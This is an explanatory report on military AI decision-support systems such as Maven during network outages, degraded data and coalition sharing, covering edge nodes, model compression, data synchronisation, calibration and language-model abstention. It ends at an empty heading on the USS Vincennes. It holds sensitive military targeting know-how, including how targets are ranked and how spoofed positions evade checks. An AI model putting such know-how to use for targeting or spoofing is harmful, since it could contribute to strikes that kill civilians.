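# Military AI decision systems in disconnected, degraded and coalition operations: resilience, pausing of updates and rollback

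## The systems, the conditions and the three requirements

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to turn data into assessments or recommendations that people act on. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone video, merge reports from many sensors on one map, draft intelligence summaries and suggest which unit should act next. Examples include the United States' Maven Smart System, Ukraine's Delta, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

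All of these systems need data, which usually arrives over a network. In war, opponents jam radios, break into computers and attack satellites. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. Allies fighting together are also not allowed to see all of one another's intelligence, which limits the data further.

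### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to label objects in drone imagery, because US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch the video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

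In outline, a targeting task in Maven starts with image-recognition models, which scan a satellite or drone feed and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst checks the label and selects the object. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, has said that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems and moved the detections between them by hand.

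Maven also uses language models to answer questions in plain English, process documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Another tool tracks the rules on what foreign partners may see and sends releasable products to their networks.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes Maven's spread beyond targeting into logistics, readiness and budgeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines a decision-support system by six functions: it ingests data of many kinds, generates insights suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares its knowledge base, and connects directly to older military systems. For example, an air defender might see approaching aircraft, while a logistics planner sees which artillery units will run short of shells. *Beyond Targeting*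 includes under sharing the ability to filter information by release rules and to choose what to send first to a user with little bandwidth.

Officials mostly measure Maven by headcount and speed, which don't show how often the system or its users were wrong. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Comparing an exercise with a war probably makes the software look better than it is. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Stanley credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

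Newer American documents may call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to make that substitution, and the office that runs Maven is now called the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from a human operator. A drone that finds and hits its own target after launch meets this definition. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that Palantir, Maven's maker, says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets. By that account, Maven is not an autonomous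 weapon. Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven, was not connected to weapons either. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it sat on top of existing software and could not trigger anything in the physical world.

That boundary may change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which assigns targets to drones will soon be able to select and engage targets, as the directive defines those terms, so the definition should cover software as well as munitions. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisages systems in which AI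 initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

A decision-support system can also end up making the decisions in practice. If an officer approves every recommendation within two seconds, the system still meets the definition of decision support, but the approval no longer protects anyone. Researchers call this tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output "automation bias".

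### An invented brigade headquarters

A hypothetical brigade headquarters in a three-nation coalition helps explain the remaining terms. It runs an image detector that marks vehicles in drone video, with version 7 in use and version 8 waiting. It also runs a language-model agent that drafts intelligence summaries. Its link to the wider network carries 2 megabits a second, or 0.9 gigabytes an hour uninterrupted. The link then fails for 72 hours, in which it could have carried about 65 gigabytes.

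The detector and the agent each contain a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Training produces the *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. *Inference* means running the trained model on new data, such as the next frame of video. It takes far less computing power than training, so a headquarters may be able to do it on its own.

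An *agent* is an AI model that can use tools and carry out several steps without a prompt for each one. The brigade's agent searches the message archive, opens the reports it finds, compares times and places, and writes a draft. A chatbot answers one question and waits for the next. Kahn described the Pentagon's use of Claude in early 2026 as closer to a chatbot than to an agent. By June, Stanley was announcing a network of AI agents for commanders.

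*Configuration* means everything that determines how a system behaves: model weights, instructions, reference data, memory, tools, permissions and thresholds. A system's behaviour can therefore change even when its weights stay the same. Suppose the detector gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1 and displays only those above 0.8. If a technician lowers that threshold to 0.6, analysts see more vehicles on the map, and probably more false detections. Adding a document to the agent's reference library can likewise change its summaries.

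These programs can run in a *cloud*, meaning large remote data centres that users reach over a network, or on an *edge node*, a computer that is kept with the unit using it and can run AI models locally. An edge node can be as large as the deployable data centre that the company Armada has supplied to the US Navy, which acts as an intelligence server aboard a warship (The Washington Times, 2026). The brigade might keep its own in the back of a truck.

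An *air-gapped network* is designed to have no connection to any outside network, so people carry data in and out on discs or drives. This is different from being cut off, because computers inside the network may exchange data across a whole theatre of war. A unit that relies on the network can still be cut off if it loses its link to the rest of it.

*Classification* sets how strictly a state guards a piece of information, usually according to the harm its disclosure would cause. Networks are graded the same way. Until October 2026, US Marines could reach Maven only through SIPRNet, the American network for secret material. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes a new licence that opens it on any network to which a user has authorised access. *Release level* is the set of countries or organisations allowed to see a piece of information. An allied colonel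 with the highest clearance at home is still not allowed to open a secret file marked for Americans only.

### Disconnected, degraded, coalition

Military writers group most communication problems under the abbreviation DDIL, for denied, degraded, intermittent and limited. *Future-Proofing the Tactical Edge* (2025) uses DIL, for disconnected, intermittent and limited. Both abbreviations describe the network, but a decision-support system can have problems even when its network is working perfectly.

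A system is *disconnected* when it has no link to the wider network, whether for minutes or weeks. It is *degraded* when it still works but its inputs, links or computing power are poor, late, missing or tampered with. It operates in *coalition* conditions when it serves people from several nations who have unequal rights to see its data. Each condition can occur alone.

During the 72 hours of disconnection, the brigade's own drones may still send sharp video to the edge node over local radio, and the detector then works exactly as well as it did the day before. The founder of Scaleout, a company that builds such systems, told TechRadar that a cut-off node continues inference with its last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns. This is a vendor's description of a design, and it includes no measure of how well the design performs in combat.

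Degradation without disconnection can be far more dangerous, because operators may see no sign of a fault. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a preliminary military assessment that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since been converted to civilian use. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials thought human error more likely. Nothing in the account suggests that a communications link failed. The data was out of date, and a better connection would not have made it current. Low-quality input is another form of degradation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that a classifier trained on high-resolution images may perform badly when combat yields only low-resolution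 ones.

Coalition partners can run into problems even when their links work and their data are sound. NATO officials have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems, according to Kreps (2025) in *AI on the Frontline*. If the detector gives a possible missile launcher a score of 0.75, the launcher will appear on the map of an ally whose threshold is 0.7 but not on the map of one whose threshold is 0.8. Buying the same product also does not necessarily give allies access to each other's data. Poland's planned contract for Maven leaves the data under the full control of the Polish forces, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

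The conditions often occur together, and one can cause another. By the third day of the outage, the agent's reference library is three days out of date, so the disconnected system is now also degraded, without further enemy action.

### The three requirements

The first requirement is that the system keep working without the network. The brigade must be able to run the detector and the agent on its own edge node, with whatever data it holds, for at least the 72 hours.

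Second, the system must let the brigade share findings with allies without exposing sources. The brigade shares *derived intelligence*, which is a finding drawn from collected material and passed on without that material. For example, it might report "armoured company moving north" without sharing the intercepted call that revealed the movement. Such findings often travel through a *cross-domain solution*, a controlled gateway that moves data between networks of different classification or release levels.

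Third, commanders must be able to pause, review or reverse updates. A *pause* is a decision to keep the current configuration while the system goes on running. *Suspension* means stopping use of the system, and *rollback* means returning it to an earlier approved configuration. Commanders need these options because a new version can be better on average and still contain a *regression*, a case or task that it handles worse than the old version did. Freezing all updates for the length of a war would block improvements like those that Ukraine's developers have sent to Delta within days while units were fighting. Users also have to adjust when a model changes. Kahn worries that they will watch for the old model's mistakes while the replacement makes new ones.

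Meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet. Suppose the brigade installs version 8 an hour before the link fails, and ten hours into the outage engineers at home discover that it labels ambulances as troop carriers. They order a rollback, but the order cannot arrive, and the brigade works with the faulty detector for another 62 hours. The brigade could keep version 7 on the edge node, with authority to restore it without asking, but then nobody outside would know which version produced its reports. Independence can also conflict with secrecy. To draft summaries without the link, the agent needs the intercepts and images on a computer near the front, where an enemy might capture it, and the officer who would rule on a doubtful release may be at the other end of the broken link. Secrecy can also hinder review. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to carry its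 model version, thresholds and supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct it later. An ally needs that record to judge whether a summary came from a faulty version, but release rules may prevent the brigade from sharing the supporting evidence. A rollback also does not recall the summaries that allies already have, and a notice listing which ones to discard could hint at the source.

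## Running an AI system with no connection

The simplest test of disconnected operation is to pull out the network cable, then write down which functions still work and for how long. "Works offline" is too vague a claim to buy equipment on, because a system might go on labelling vehicles for a month but refuse to let anyone log in after a day. For the hypothetical brigade, whose link fails for 72 hours, the results might look like this:

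| Function | What the edge node must hold | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Marking vehicles in drone video | Detector weights | As long as there is power |
| Drafting summaries | Language model weights, message archive | As long as there is power, but the archive ages |
| Showing positions | Maps of the area | Until the brigade leaves the mapped area |
| Logging in | User accounts and permissions | 24 hours, when stored logins expire |
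| Recording who did what | Disk space for logs | 60 hours, when the disk fills |

This brigade fails its 72-hour requirement at hour 24 because its logins expire, even though both of its AI models still work. Longer-lasting logins would fix this, but they would also let a soldier keep using the node after headquarters has withdrawn their access, because the node can't receive the withdrawal while disconnected. Software that regularly checks its licence with the manufacturer can also stop working without a connection.

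Scaleout's founder told TechRadar that suitable computers are already on the market but that energy is a harder problem, since every processor competes with sensors and radios for it. A workstation that draws 300 watts uses 21.6 kilowatt-hours in 72 hours, and somebody has to bring the fuel or batteries. The founder also described a demonstration with the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors in which an onboard computer ran image recognition at −18°C with no connection.

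### Fitting a model onto a small computer

A model's weights have to fit in the computer's memory. Each weight usually takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 30 billion weights (also called parameters) needs about 60 gigabytes. *Quantisation* means storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one, and the model shrinks to about 15 gigabytes plus some overhead. Meta quantised Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), this cut the model's memory needs from over 55 gigabytes to under 20, which is small enough for one consumer graphics card.

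*Distillation* means training a small model to imitate a larger one. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small model that spent most of its first training stage learning to match the probabilities that Meta's much larger Muse Spark gave to the most likely next words.

Smaller models generally make more mistakes. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model on a mixture of chat requests and exam questions. The version with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 49%, and the one with 32 billion succeeded on about 70% but needs eight times the memory at the same precision. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran the 4-billion version on a phone at three levels of precision, and on two workstation processors. The energy column below is power multiplied by time.

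| Hardware | Bits per weight | Correct | Power | Time per question | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 16 | 42.5% | 12 W | 92.5 s | 1,110 J |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 | 40.5% | 11 W | 55.2 s | 607 J |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 4 | 38.0% | 9.5 W | 36.8 s | 350 J |
| Apple M4 Max | 4 | 44.5% | 240 W | 3.5 s | 840 J |
| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 4 | 44.5% | 220 W | 2.5 s | 550 J |

On the phone, reducing the model's precision from 16 bits to 4 lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and energy use by about two thirds. A patrol running on batteries might well accept that loss of accuracy. A headquarters with a generator would probably prefer an answer in three seconds to one in 37.

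Compression below 4 bits is much riskier. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compressed a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with AWQ, a common method. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks was 72.5% at 16 bits, 73.2% at 4 bits and 45.7% at 3 bits. They used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so the small rise at 4 bits isn't meaningful, but the fall of 27 points at 3 bits is too large to be chance. With another method, GPTQ, the 3-bit score was 67.1%. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) had also found that 4-bit weights caused almost no loss and that 3-bit weights were risky. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 compressed configurations and found that the damage depended on the model's size, the method and the task as well as the number of bits. An armed force therefore has to test the compressed file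 it will install rather than rely on scores for the uncompressed model.

Compression can also fail to save time. Lian and colleagues found that compressed models often wrote longer chains of reasoning before answering. On one benchmark the 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the 16-bit model 285, even though 4-bit compression typically speeds up each token (a word or piece of a word) by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. The evidence on energy is mixed. *Hydra* (2026) found that lower precision reduced the energy per token on Orin and Thor, two Nvidia computers for edge use. *LoopQ* (2026) measured robot-control models running on the Thor in a continuous loop of sensing and acting, and found that lower precision never reduced total energy. Anyone planning how many batteries to carry should measure energy per finished task.

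Distillation can produce large gains on narrow tasks. In *DuoMem* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model went from completing 4.3% of the tasks in a simulated environment to 77.9%, compared with 87.1% for its 72-billion-parameter teacher. Some of the improvement came from notes that the teacher wrote in advance and the small model read before each task, so the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar work. Results for small agents also vary widely between tests. Muse Glimmer scored 75.5% on MCPAtlas, which tests tool use, and 23.5% on a set of multi-step banking tasks. The brigade can't infer from either score how well such a model would search its message archive.

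There is some evidence on military questions, mostly from EdgeRunner AI, which sells a 20-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, on four sets of military questions at three reasoning settings, and reported that it matched or beat GPT-5 in all but two of the twelve comparisons. One exception was combat medicine at the highest reasoning setting, where EdgeRunner's model made about 70% more errors than GPT-5.

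The word "matched" is also a little too strong. On 142 cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5, which the company counts as a tie because the test is too small to rule out chance. Another AI model graded the answers. The company keeps the questions secret, though US military staff and civil servants can ask to audit them. On a MacBook Air, the base model produced 23 tokens a second, so an average answer of 2,625 tokens would take almost two minutes. The US Army's AI centre has since helped build an Army version for air-gapped computers, and EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate* reports up to 37% fewer errors on six new benchmarks.

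A cut-off unit would have a useful model, though not the best one available. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, and that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use.

### Keeping one picture on separated nodes

A common operational picture is a shared map of friendly and enemy forces. To maintain one through an outage, each node keeps its own copy, records changes locally, and exchanges them with other nodes when a link returns. Until then, the copies increasingly differ.

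No software can fully prevent this. The *CAP theorem*, which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, concerns three properties of data held on several computers:

- *Consistency*: every read returns the latest write, as if there were only one copy.
- *Availability*: every request to a working node gets an answer.
- *Partition tolerance*: the guarantees hold even when the network loses messages between nodes.

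The theorem states that no system can guarantee all three. To prove this, suppose nodes A and B can't exchange messages. An analyst enters a vehicle's new position at A, and then a colleague asks B where the vehicle is. B hasn't received the update. If it returns the old position, the system isn't consistent, and if it waits for the link to return, the system isn't available.

Any link may fail in a war, and a system that is cut off can give either an answer that may be old or no answer. An old position is usually better than none, as long as the screen shows how old it is. For other data, consistency matters more. If two units share a stock of ten missiles and each unit's node can assign them while disconnected, the nodes might assign twelve in total. The units can avoid this by allocating five missiles to each node beforehand, so that neither needs data from the other.

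Edits to the same record cause more trouble. Suppose A and B both hold track 41, the record of one vehicle, which carries the label "unknown truck". Node A's clock has drifted and is now five seconds fast. While the nodes are apart, two analysts watch the vehicle from different drones:

1. At 14:00:00, A's analyst changes the label to "troop carrier". Node A stamps the edit 14:00:05.
2. At 14:00:03, B's analyst sees a red cross on the roof and changes the label to "ambulance". Node B stamps the edit 14:00:03.

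A common rule for merging copies is *last writer wins*, which keeps the edit with the latest timestamp. When the link returns, both nodes keep "troop carrier" and delete "ambulance" without warning anyone, although the analyst entered "ambulance" later, because the nodes' clocks disagree. A clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million drifts about five seconds in 72 hours, so ordinary drift only matters for edits made seconds apart. If a technician restarts a node without a time signal and sets its clock by hand, the error could be minutes. Even with perfect clocks, the rule would still delete one analyst's observation, and the later observation isn't always the right one.

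A *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT) is a data structure with a merge rule that gives the same result whatever order the edits arrive in, even if some arrive twice. One kind, the multi-value register, keeps both labels by counting edits instead of comparing clocks. Suppose that before the split the track's counter was (A: 3, B: 5), meaning three edits at A and five at B. A's new edit makes it (4, 5), and B's makes it (3, 6). Each counter is higher than the other in one place, so neither analyst had seen the other's edit. The software keeps both labels and sets the counter to (4, 6). An analyst at A can then look at the video and choose "ambulance", which moves the counter to (5, 6) and replaces both earlier labels on every node.

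The counters can't show which label is true, so a person still has to check. After three days without a connection, there might be hundreds of such conflicts, and the staff would need to resolve the ones that affect a strike first. A buyer can't tell how a product handles conflicts from the term "CRDT" alone, because last writer wins can also be built as a CRDT. Under that rule, all the nodes agree, but possibly on the wrong label. The buyer should therefore ask what happens to the edit that loses.

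### What the field trials have reported

Special Operations Command Pacific is developing small computing nodes for troops who are far from any large data centre. Its technology chief, Bala Selvam, has said that Indo-Pacific Command, which runs US operations across the region, has its second-largest data centre 9,000 miles from its Hawaii headquarters. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* describes a plan that Selvam drew up with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The plan replaces nodes built for divisions of 20,000 or more with smaller ones that need less power and should be harder to target.

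Joshua Hobgood of AWS said the plan's designers at first expected to have connectivity until a conflict began and to run most inference in Amazon's cloud. Over the next few months, he and Selvam concluded that smaller models could do useful work in the field. Defense One reports no test results, and it describes the nodes as battalion-sized in one place and brigade-sized in another.

Selvam's method for finding out what staff needed may be more useful to other forces than the hardware. He asked senior leaders to list everything they expected people to do, and they came up with about ten items. He then took away everyone's computers and made them do those tasks on whiteboards. He returned each program once they could say what they needed it for. A command that has done this knows which functions to check when it disconnects from the network.

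The Marine Corps is running a larger effort, Project Dynamis, to bring AI-supported command to front-line units. The project already existed in 2024, but a memorandum formally established it in September 2025. Since that December it has proceeded through short exercises called serials. DVIDS's *Project Dynamis Accelerates Development of Next Generation Battle Management Command and Control* (2026) records that the third serial, in January and February 2026, connected decentralised networking tools for the first time. The fifth, in March, used a *mesh network*, in which each radio can pass on data for others, so that losing one radio need not break the network. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026), the team also worked on ways for lower-level units to use Maven data with "denied or degraded communications". The article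 gives only one performance figure, a reduction of up to 80% in the time needed to keep aircraft and rockets out of each other's way. That reduction came from sharing rocket flight paths digitally, so it reflects performance with a working network.

In July 2026, the software company Ditto announced that the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis would evaluate its peer-to-peer networking. Most networked software sends data through a server, so even two soldiers standing side by side can't share data through it if the server fails. According to ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking*, Ditto's software lets their devices synchronise directly over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or military radio. Dynamis is also delivering four trial kits of mesh-network equipment. MCTSSA, the Marine Corps unit that trains troops on the kits, says each one includes handheld devices,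 several kinds of radio and a terminal for Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments.

None of these accounts gives the result of a cable test. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* reports that it was hard to learn whether the Marines had ever cut off the cloud itself in an experiment, rather than just weakening some radio links. Colonel Jason Quinter, who then led Dynamis, said in 2024 of JADC2, the Pentagon's wider plan to connect its forces, "Without cloud, JADC2 just is not going to come to fruition." The Marines may have run such a test and kept the results secret, but the public record doesn't show which functions would survive, or for how many hours.

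### A software fault and drone strikes

Connections can fail without jamming. On 24 July 2025 Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed for about two and a half hours. Ukraine's armed forces depend on it along the entire front, according to The Kyiv Independent, and the country had received more than 50,000 terminals by that April. Protz (2025) reports in *Starlink back online overnight* that the outage affected combat zones, and quotes SpaceX's explanation that key software services running the core of the network had failed. Starlink's roughly 8,000 satellites protected it well against the loss of any one of them, but not against a fault in software they all relied on. A spare Starlink terminal would not have helped either. An interviewee in Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* called for local communication systems that don't need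 the internet.

An AI system that depends on a remote data centre can also lose service when the data centre itself is damaged. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged equipment there. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites, called availability zones, so that one can take over if another burns down or loses power. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so backup plans that relied on spreading work across zones failed. Later that month drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, though Capacity's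 *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) notes that Amazon did not confirm direct damage. The US military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its systems.

A brigade with a complete edge node could have kept working through both failures. But a node in a truck is easier to destroy than a distant data centre, and it may have no second zone. The brigade would need at least one spare node, parked somewhere else.

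### Central or local computing

Central computing can be more efficient because a data centre can process many users' questions together, which a node serving one small staff mostly can't. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 questions at once on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre processor, cut the energy per question from 6,449 joules to 548 for an 8-billion-parameter model. They also ran the same larger model as an agent on an Apple M4 Max and on a server with eight data-centre processors. Accuracy was similar (14% and 16%), but the Apple machine took 52 seconds per task, compared with 5 on the server, and used about twice the energy.

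Central computing also makes control easier. Scaleout's founder, who sells edge software, concedes that a central system offers a consistent picture and a clear place to approve models and enforce security. The supplier may gain some control as well. OpenAI announced in March that its military contracts would not permit fully autonomous weapons, because these would require edge deployment. A government that doesn't want a company to have that control might see this as a reason to run its systems locally.

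Language models with 20 or 30 billion parameters now run on laptops and single graphics cards, which weakens one older argument for the cloud. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) held that language models needed regional cloud services because they used so many resources. That remains true of the largest models.

The main argument for local computing is that it keeps working when the link or the data centre fails, but it also has advantages in normal conditions. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* points out that local processing saves bandwidth, shortens delays and keeps raw data off the network. It also lets a unit transmit less, which matters because an enemy can find a command post by its radio signals. The main drawback is that each disconnected node has data on only part of the battlefield, and that data gets older by the hour.

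Both CSIS and Scaleout's founder recommend a hybrid, with central coordination while the link works and limited local functions when it doesn't. This seems right, but it matters which work stays local. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of civilian traffic in which four small models could answer 80.7% of questions correctly, leaving 19.3% for a large model in the cloud. A headquarters that divided its work this way would save a lot of energy in peacetime, but when the link failed it would lose the large model's help on the hardest fifth of its questions.

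## Degraded data and what a cut-off system may decide

A node that passes the cable test can still give bad answers, because its data gets older and its sensors may be failing or under attack. *Graceful degradation* means that performance falls in step with the quality of the inputs and the system shows users how far it has fallen. Suppose the brigade's detector finds 90 of every 100 vehicles in clear weather and 50 in thick smoke. If the screen warns of the drop, the staff can send a patrol to check the smoky area. Without a warning, they may assume the empty parts of the map are safe.

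### Missing, stale, noisy and spoofed data

*Missing data* never arrives, for example because a drone has crashed. The danger is that software fills the gap with something that looks like an observation, such as the last known value. Even a blank patch of map is ambiguous, since a drone may have searched the area and found nothing, or no drone may have searched it. The map should show these two cases differently.

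*Stale data* was correct when a sensor collected it but may no longer be. Suppose a drone last saw a vehicle 30 minutes ago, and the vehicle can drive at 40 km/h. It may now be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, or roughly four fifths of Greater London. The area grows with the square of the time, so it is about 140 square kilometres after 10 minutes and 5,000 after an hour. Rivers, roads and the vehicle's last heading narrow the search, but the map should still show a growing circle, because a sharp dot is misleading.

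A building's use can change while its location stays the same, as happened with the school in Minab. Circles on the map don't show this, so for a fixed site the map needs the date on which somebody last confirmed what the site was.

*Noisy data* contains random errors, and averaging reduces them. If each reading of a parked vehicle's position has a typical error of 100 metres, the average of 25 independent readings has a typical error of 100 ÷ √25, or 20 metres.

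*Spoofed data* is false data that an enemy has planted, and averaging does not correct it. If a fake satellite-navigation signal shifts every reading by 2 km, the average is also wrong by 2 km, and the close agreement between the readings makes it look precise. Keeping all the nodes in agreement doesn't help either, because they can all agree on the forged position. Better defences are digital signatures on reports, comparison with a different kind of sensor, and checks for impossible movement, such as a truck that appears to travel 3 km in 10 seconds (1,080 km/h). An enemy can evade the movement check by shifting the position a few metres at a time. A second source helps only if it is independent, and allies' reports sometimes share one origin.

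### When to trust a confidence score

The detector's confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the detections scored 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, testers group detections by score and find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. Suppose that in smoke 200 detections score about 0.9 but only 130 (65%) are correct, and 100 score about 0.6 but 50 (50%) are correct. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error is 0.20.

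Calibration depends on the data as well as the model. A detector whose scores are well calibrated in a desert test may give badly inflated scores in a smoky town, which is a problem for any rule that ties action to a fixed score. Kreps suggests that services and allies standardise how operators respond to AI outputs: a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would go to a person for review, and a low one would require more collection. Common thresholds would stop two allies from treating the same image differently. But if only 65% of identifications scored at 0.9 are correct in smoke, a threshold set in clear weather would authorise immediate action on many wrong identifications.

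Someone therefore has to keep comparing scores with confirmed results after the system enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so officials may still arrange monitoring.

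*Out-of-distribution detection* is a separate check on whether an input resembles the training data. It is needed because many classifiers divide their confidence among the categories they have learned. A detector trained only on tanks, trucks and cars may label a combine harvester a tank with a score of 0.95. One common method measures how far an image lies from the training images in the model's internal representation, and flags it if it is too far. If engineers set the limit so that 95% of familiar images pass, the check will wrongly flag 500 of every 10,000. The check offers little protection against a good decoy, because an enemy builds it to resemble the training data.

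*Selective prediction* means that the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains and passes the case to a person. Two quantities describe the result:

- Coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases
- Selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

The table applies them to 1,000 images, with invented numbers.

| Conditions | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
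|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no abstaining | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% |
| Clear, threshold 0.8 | 700 | 21 | 70% | 3% |
| Smoke, scores fall with image quality | 400 | 12 | 40% | 3% |
| Smoke, scores stay too high | 700 | 140 | 70% | 20% |

When confidence scores fall with image quality, the system degrades gracefully, giving fewer answers but keeping them as reliable as before. When the scores stay too high, staff see as many answers as on a clear day, but one in five is wrong. Coverage, the share of cases the system answers, is easy to display during an outage. Selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, is harder to display because someone has to check the answers first.

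Abstaining also takes up analysts' time. At 40% coverage, 600 images go to an analyst, who would need five hours to review them at 30 seconds each. During an attack, the staff may not have five hours and will be tempted to lower the threshold.

### Language models with missing or contradictory sources

The brigade's agent writes summaries, so it can abstain by writing that the reports don't settle the question. Language models often answer anyway. In 2025, alongside its paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini therefore had 99% coverage and 76% selective risk, while gpt-5-thinking-mini had 48% coverage and 54% selective risk.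 A test that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. The paper argues that such scoring encourages models to guess.

A cut-off agent may still have documents but lack the one that matters. *Sufficient Context*, a study led by Google researchers and presented in 2025, sorted questions by whether the documents supplied with them contained enough information for an answer. Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents, and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. Incomplete material seems to have made the model much more likely to answer. Larger models did well with sufficient documents, but when the documents fell short they too often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The researchers then used a check for sufficiency together with the model's own confidence to decide when it should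 answer. Among the questions it answered, this raised the share answered correctly by up to 10%.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model recognize when it should not answer. *AbstentionBench*, published by Meta researchers in 2025, tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had false premises, outdated information or missing details. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction improved the results. *FaithEval*, from Salesforce researchers, included contradictory sources. It gave models passages that supported different answers to the same question, and the right response was to report the conflict. Leading models often struggled on its tests, and larger models did not always do better.

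Those experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may abstain more reliably. The brigade can test its own agent with little effort. It could take 100 questions that the message archive answers, delete the report containing each answer, and count how often the agent still answers. Then it could restore the reports, add another that contradicts each one, and count how many of the agent's summaries mention the disagreement.

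### The USS Vincennes, 1988

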